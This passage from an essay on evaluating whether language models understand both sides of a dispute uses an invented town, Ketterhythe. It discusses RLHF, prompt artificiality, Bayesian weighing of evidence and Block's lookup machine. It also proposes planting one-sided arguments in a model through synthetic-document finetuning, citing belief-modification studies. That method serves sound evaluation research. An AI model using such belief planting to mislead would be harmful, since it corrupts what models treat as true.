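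*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provides some related evidence. It compares models trained to imitate example answers with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers of the kind people prefer. The rewarded models handled unfamiliar inputs better but wrote less varied text. By some measures, their answers to different inputs were also more alike, as we would expect if this training encourages templates. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks were summarising posts and following instructions.

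A base model, which has had no post-training, doesn't reliably follow requests, so the tester would have to give it the beginning of a document, such as a newspaper report on the council's plan, and let it continue. If the model accurately imitates a dull local paper, it will write a dull report, even if it could have explained the diggers' objection in the style of a better paper. The tester should therefore try several openings, including a letter from a digger and a long magazine article.

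If the base model gave specific reasons and the post-trained version didn't, post-training would be the likely cause of the difference. If neither gave specific reasons, the comparison would be less conclusive, because the tester might have chosen the wrong openings.

### A puzzle or a fairy tale

Recognising that the setting is artificial could raise or lower a model's score. Ketterhythe doesn't sound like a real town, and a description of three groups whose debts fall due in different weeks looks like an exercise. A model that treats the sheet as a logic puzzle may search it for a hidden solution and do better than it would on an ordinary request. A model that treats it as the setting of a fantasy game may add a wise old ferryman and a harvest festival, and may neglect the debts.

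Models seem to notice artificial prompts. Chalkidis asked three people and three models to rank prompts by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained a real prompt, a templated one and one written by Claude. People ranked the templated prompt first about 25% of the time, and models about 16%. The models also agreed with one another much more than the people did. But the models had been asked to judge the prompts, and the study doesn't show that models answer differently when they recognise a prompt as artificial.

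A tester can check whether the artificial setting matters by changing only the stated reason for the request. One version could come from a teacher preparing a class on local government, another from someone writing a novel, and a third from someone who says openly that it is a test. If the quality of the reasons in the essays hardly changes, the artificial setting probably isn't important. If it changes a lot, the tester has to say which kind of request the result applies to.

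### Would people do better?

People also write hollow balanced pieces. School essays often say that there are good arguments on both sides, and professionals sometimes invent or exaggerate a second side. A well-known example is American press coverage of climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a sample of articles from four leading newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes explain all of it, although scientists largely agreed by then that humans contributed.

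This doesn't show that the journalists couldn't understand climate science. They had deadlines, limited space and a professional rule about quoting both sides, and a model writes a balanced essay under similar conditions. A teacher who receives a hollow essay can ask the student what the diggers would lose. It is fair to ask a model the same question, and a correct answer would show that the model understood more than its essay suggested.

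People may also do worse than expected on Ketterhythe. The original sheet requires them to track two debts and two seasons, and a tired reader might easily put the diggers on the wrong side. Until a reasonable number of people have tried the task, we can't say whether a model that places the diggers correctly in 15 of 20 essays is doing well or badly.

### How much does a good essay prove?

Some made-up numbers show how little one good essay should change our minds. Suppose a tester considers only two explanations of how a model writes, and initially thinks them equally likely. Either it uses a model of disagreement, M, or it relies on stock arguments, S. Bayes' rule gives the probability of M after seeing a result, E:

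P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / [P(E | M) × P(M) + P(E | S) × P(S)]

Suppose the chance of a good essay is 0.9 if the model of disagreement is the right explanation, and 0.6 if stock arguments are, because stock arguments often fit. A tester who starts out 50% confident in the model of disagreement should be only 60% confident after seeing a good essay, since (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

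A passed flip test is stronger evidence than a good essay because stock arguments are less likely to produce it. With chances of 0.8 under M and 0.2 under S, the same calculation gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 for the good essay and 4 for the flip test.

The two results are probably not independent, because a program that can fit stock arguments to the first sheet is also more likely than most to fit them to the changed one. If they were independent, the tester could multiply the ratios to get odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%. But if such a program's chance of passing the changed sheet is 0.4 rather than 0.2, the second ratio falls to 2, and the two results together give 75%. For the same reason, ten good essays on one sheet are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying 1.5 by itself ten times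 would give odds of about 58 to 1 and make the tester far too confident.

A hollow essay is weak evidence against the model if post-training often makes essays hollow. With the same chances as before, a hollow essay has a probability of 0.1 under M and 0.4 under S, so it lowers the tester's estimate from 50% to 20%, a larger change than a good essay produces. Now suppose that training for even-handedness turns 40% of all good essays hollow, whichever process wrote them. The chances of a good essay fall to 0.54 and 0.36, but their ratio is still 1.5, so a good essay is as strong evidence as before. The chances of a hollow essay rise to 0.46 and 0.64, so it lowers the estimate only to about 42%.

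The starting estimate matters too. Someone who initially put the chance of a model of disagreement at 20% would reach only 27% after the good essay, or 50% after the flip test alone. The calculation also treats the two explanations as separate, but a real language model probably does some of both.

### A machine that looks everything up

Tests of a language model examine only what it writes. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of such evidence can establish intelligence. He imagined a machine that takes part in typed conversations lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies are sensible. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line.

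This machine would pass any conversational test lasting up to an hour, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it was produced. By the same argument, a machine could store an essay for every possible fact sheet and pass every flip test without representing any ferry crews or debts.

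The usual reply is that nobody could build the list of stored essays. A fact sheet with 20 details, each with ten possible values, has 10²⁰ possible versions. At 2,000 bytes per essay, the list would take up 2 × 10²³ bytes, a hundred billion times the size of a language model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each. Stuart Shieber makes a general version of this reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). The storage required grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so any machine that fits in the known universe and passes a long enough test must be doing something other than looking up answers.

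Block anticipated the objection that the list would be too large to store. He replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour. That seems right, but a tester wants to know what an actual program is probably doing, so the size of the list matters.

The reply from size rules out a complete list but not a short rule that happens to cover all the cases, and this limit matters more here. The Ketterhythe formula uses only four yes-or-no facts about each group. With three groups and outsiders who can also lend and borrow, that makes 2¹², or 4,096, possible patterns. A program could easily store the positions for all of them, or it could use the stock argument that debtors like delay and creditors don't. The number of cases matters only if the disputes differ in kind, with different sorts of loss and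 different reasons for caring, so that no short rule covers them all.

Looking inside the network, as with the probes described earlier, is one way past Block's argument. Controlling what the model has read is another.

### Planting one side of the argument

A training experiment could put arguments about an invented dispute into the training text and see what the model does with them.

Researchers would start with several identical copies of an open-weight model. They would train one on invented letters, news reports and council minutes that argue against moving the week in Ketterhythe and never mention any benefit to the kiln owners. They would train a second on documents that make the case for both sides, and a third on documents of the same length that describe the town without arguing about the week. They would then give all the copies the same fact sheet and ask for the kiln owners'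 case.

The copy trained on both sides would show what recall looks like in this dispute. If the copy trained on one side explained just as clearly that the kiln owners could collect rent on time and pay for clay late, it would have produced a case that was not in its training documents. If it only contradicted those documents, by saying that the crews don't need the extra week, it would have reversed the planted arguments without identifying what the kiln owners want. The documents could also include an odd argument that nobody could infer from the sheet, such as a claim that harvest clay brings bad luck. If this claim appeared in an essay, the researchers would know it came from the documents.

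The method for planting the documents already exists. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a model write many varied documents that treated a false statement as true, then trained other models on them. The trained models then generally answered as if the statement were true, unless it was extremely implausible.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how deep such beliefs go. It checked whether a model used the planted fact in related situations and kept to it when challenged, and whether probes could tell the fact apart from things the model had learned normally. Facts planted by training on documents often passed these checks, but facts stated only in the prompt did not. Planted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

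Both studies planted facts, so they show that the first half of the experiment is practical. They didn't test the second half, because neither planted one side of an argument and then asked for the other.

Their results also suggest a problem with the test. If documents can change what a model treats as true, a thousand letters against the move may convince it that the kiln owners have no case. It could then write a weak essay for them because its beliefs have changed, rather than because it can't work out their interests. To reduce this risk, the researchers could clearly present the arguments in the documents as the opinions of particular people. They could also ask the trained copy whether it thinks anyone in the town would benefit before having it argue for anybody.

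Training on a narrow subject can also make a model bring that subject up too often. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the training subject inside such models even while they processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the effect, so the Ketterhythe documents should be a small part of each copy's training data.

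Even a clear success could be explained by stock arguments. The copies would still have everything else from their original training, including thousands of cases in which creditors wanted their money sooner. Removing those cases would require training a model from scratch on text without any arguments about debt. That would be very expensive, and the resulting model might lack the concept of debt.
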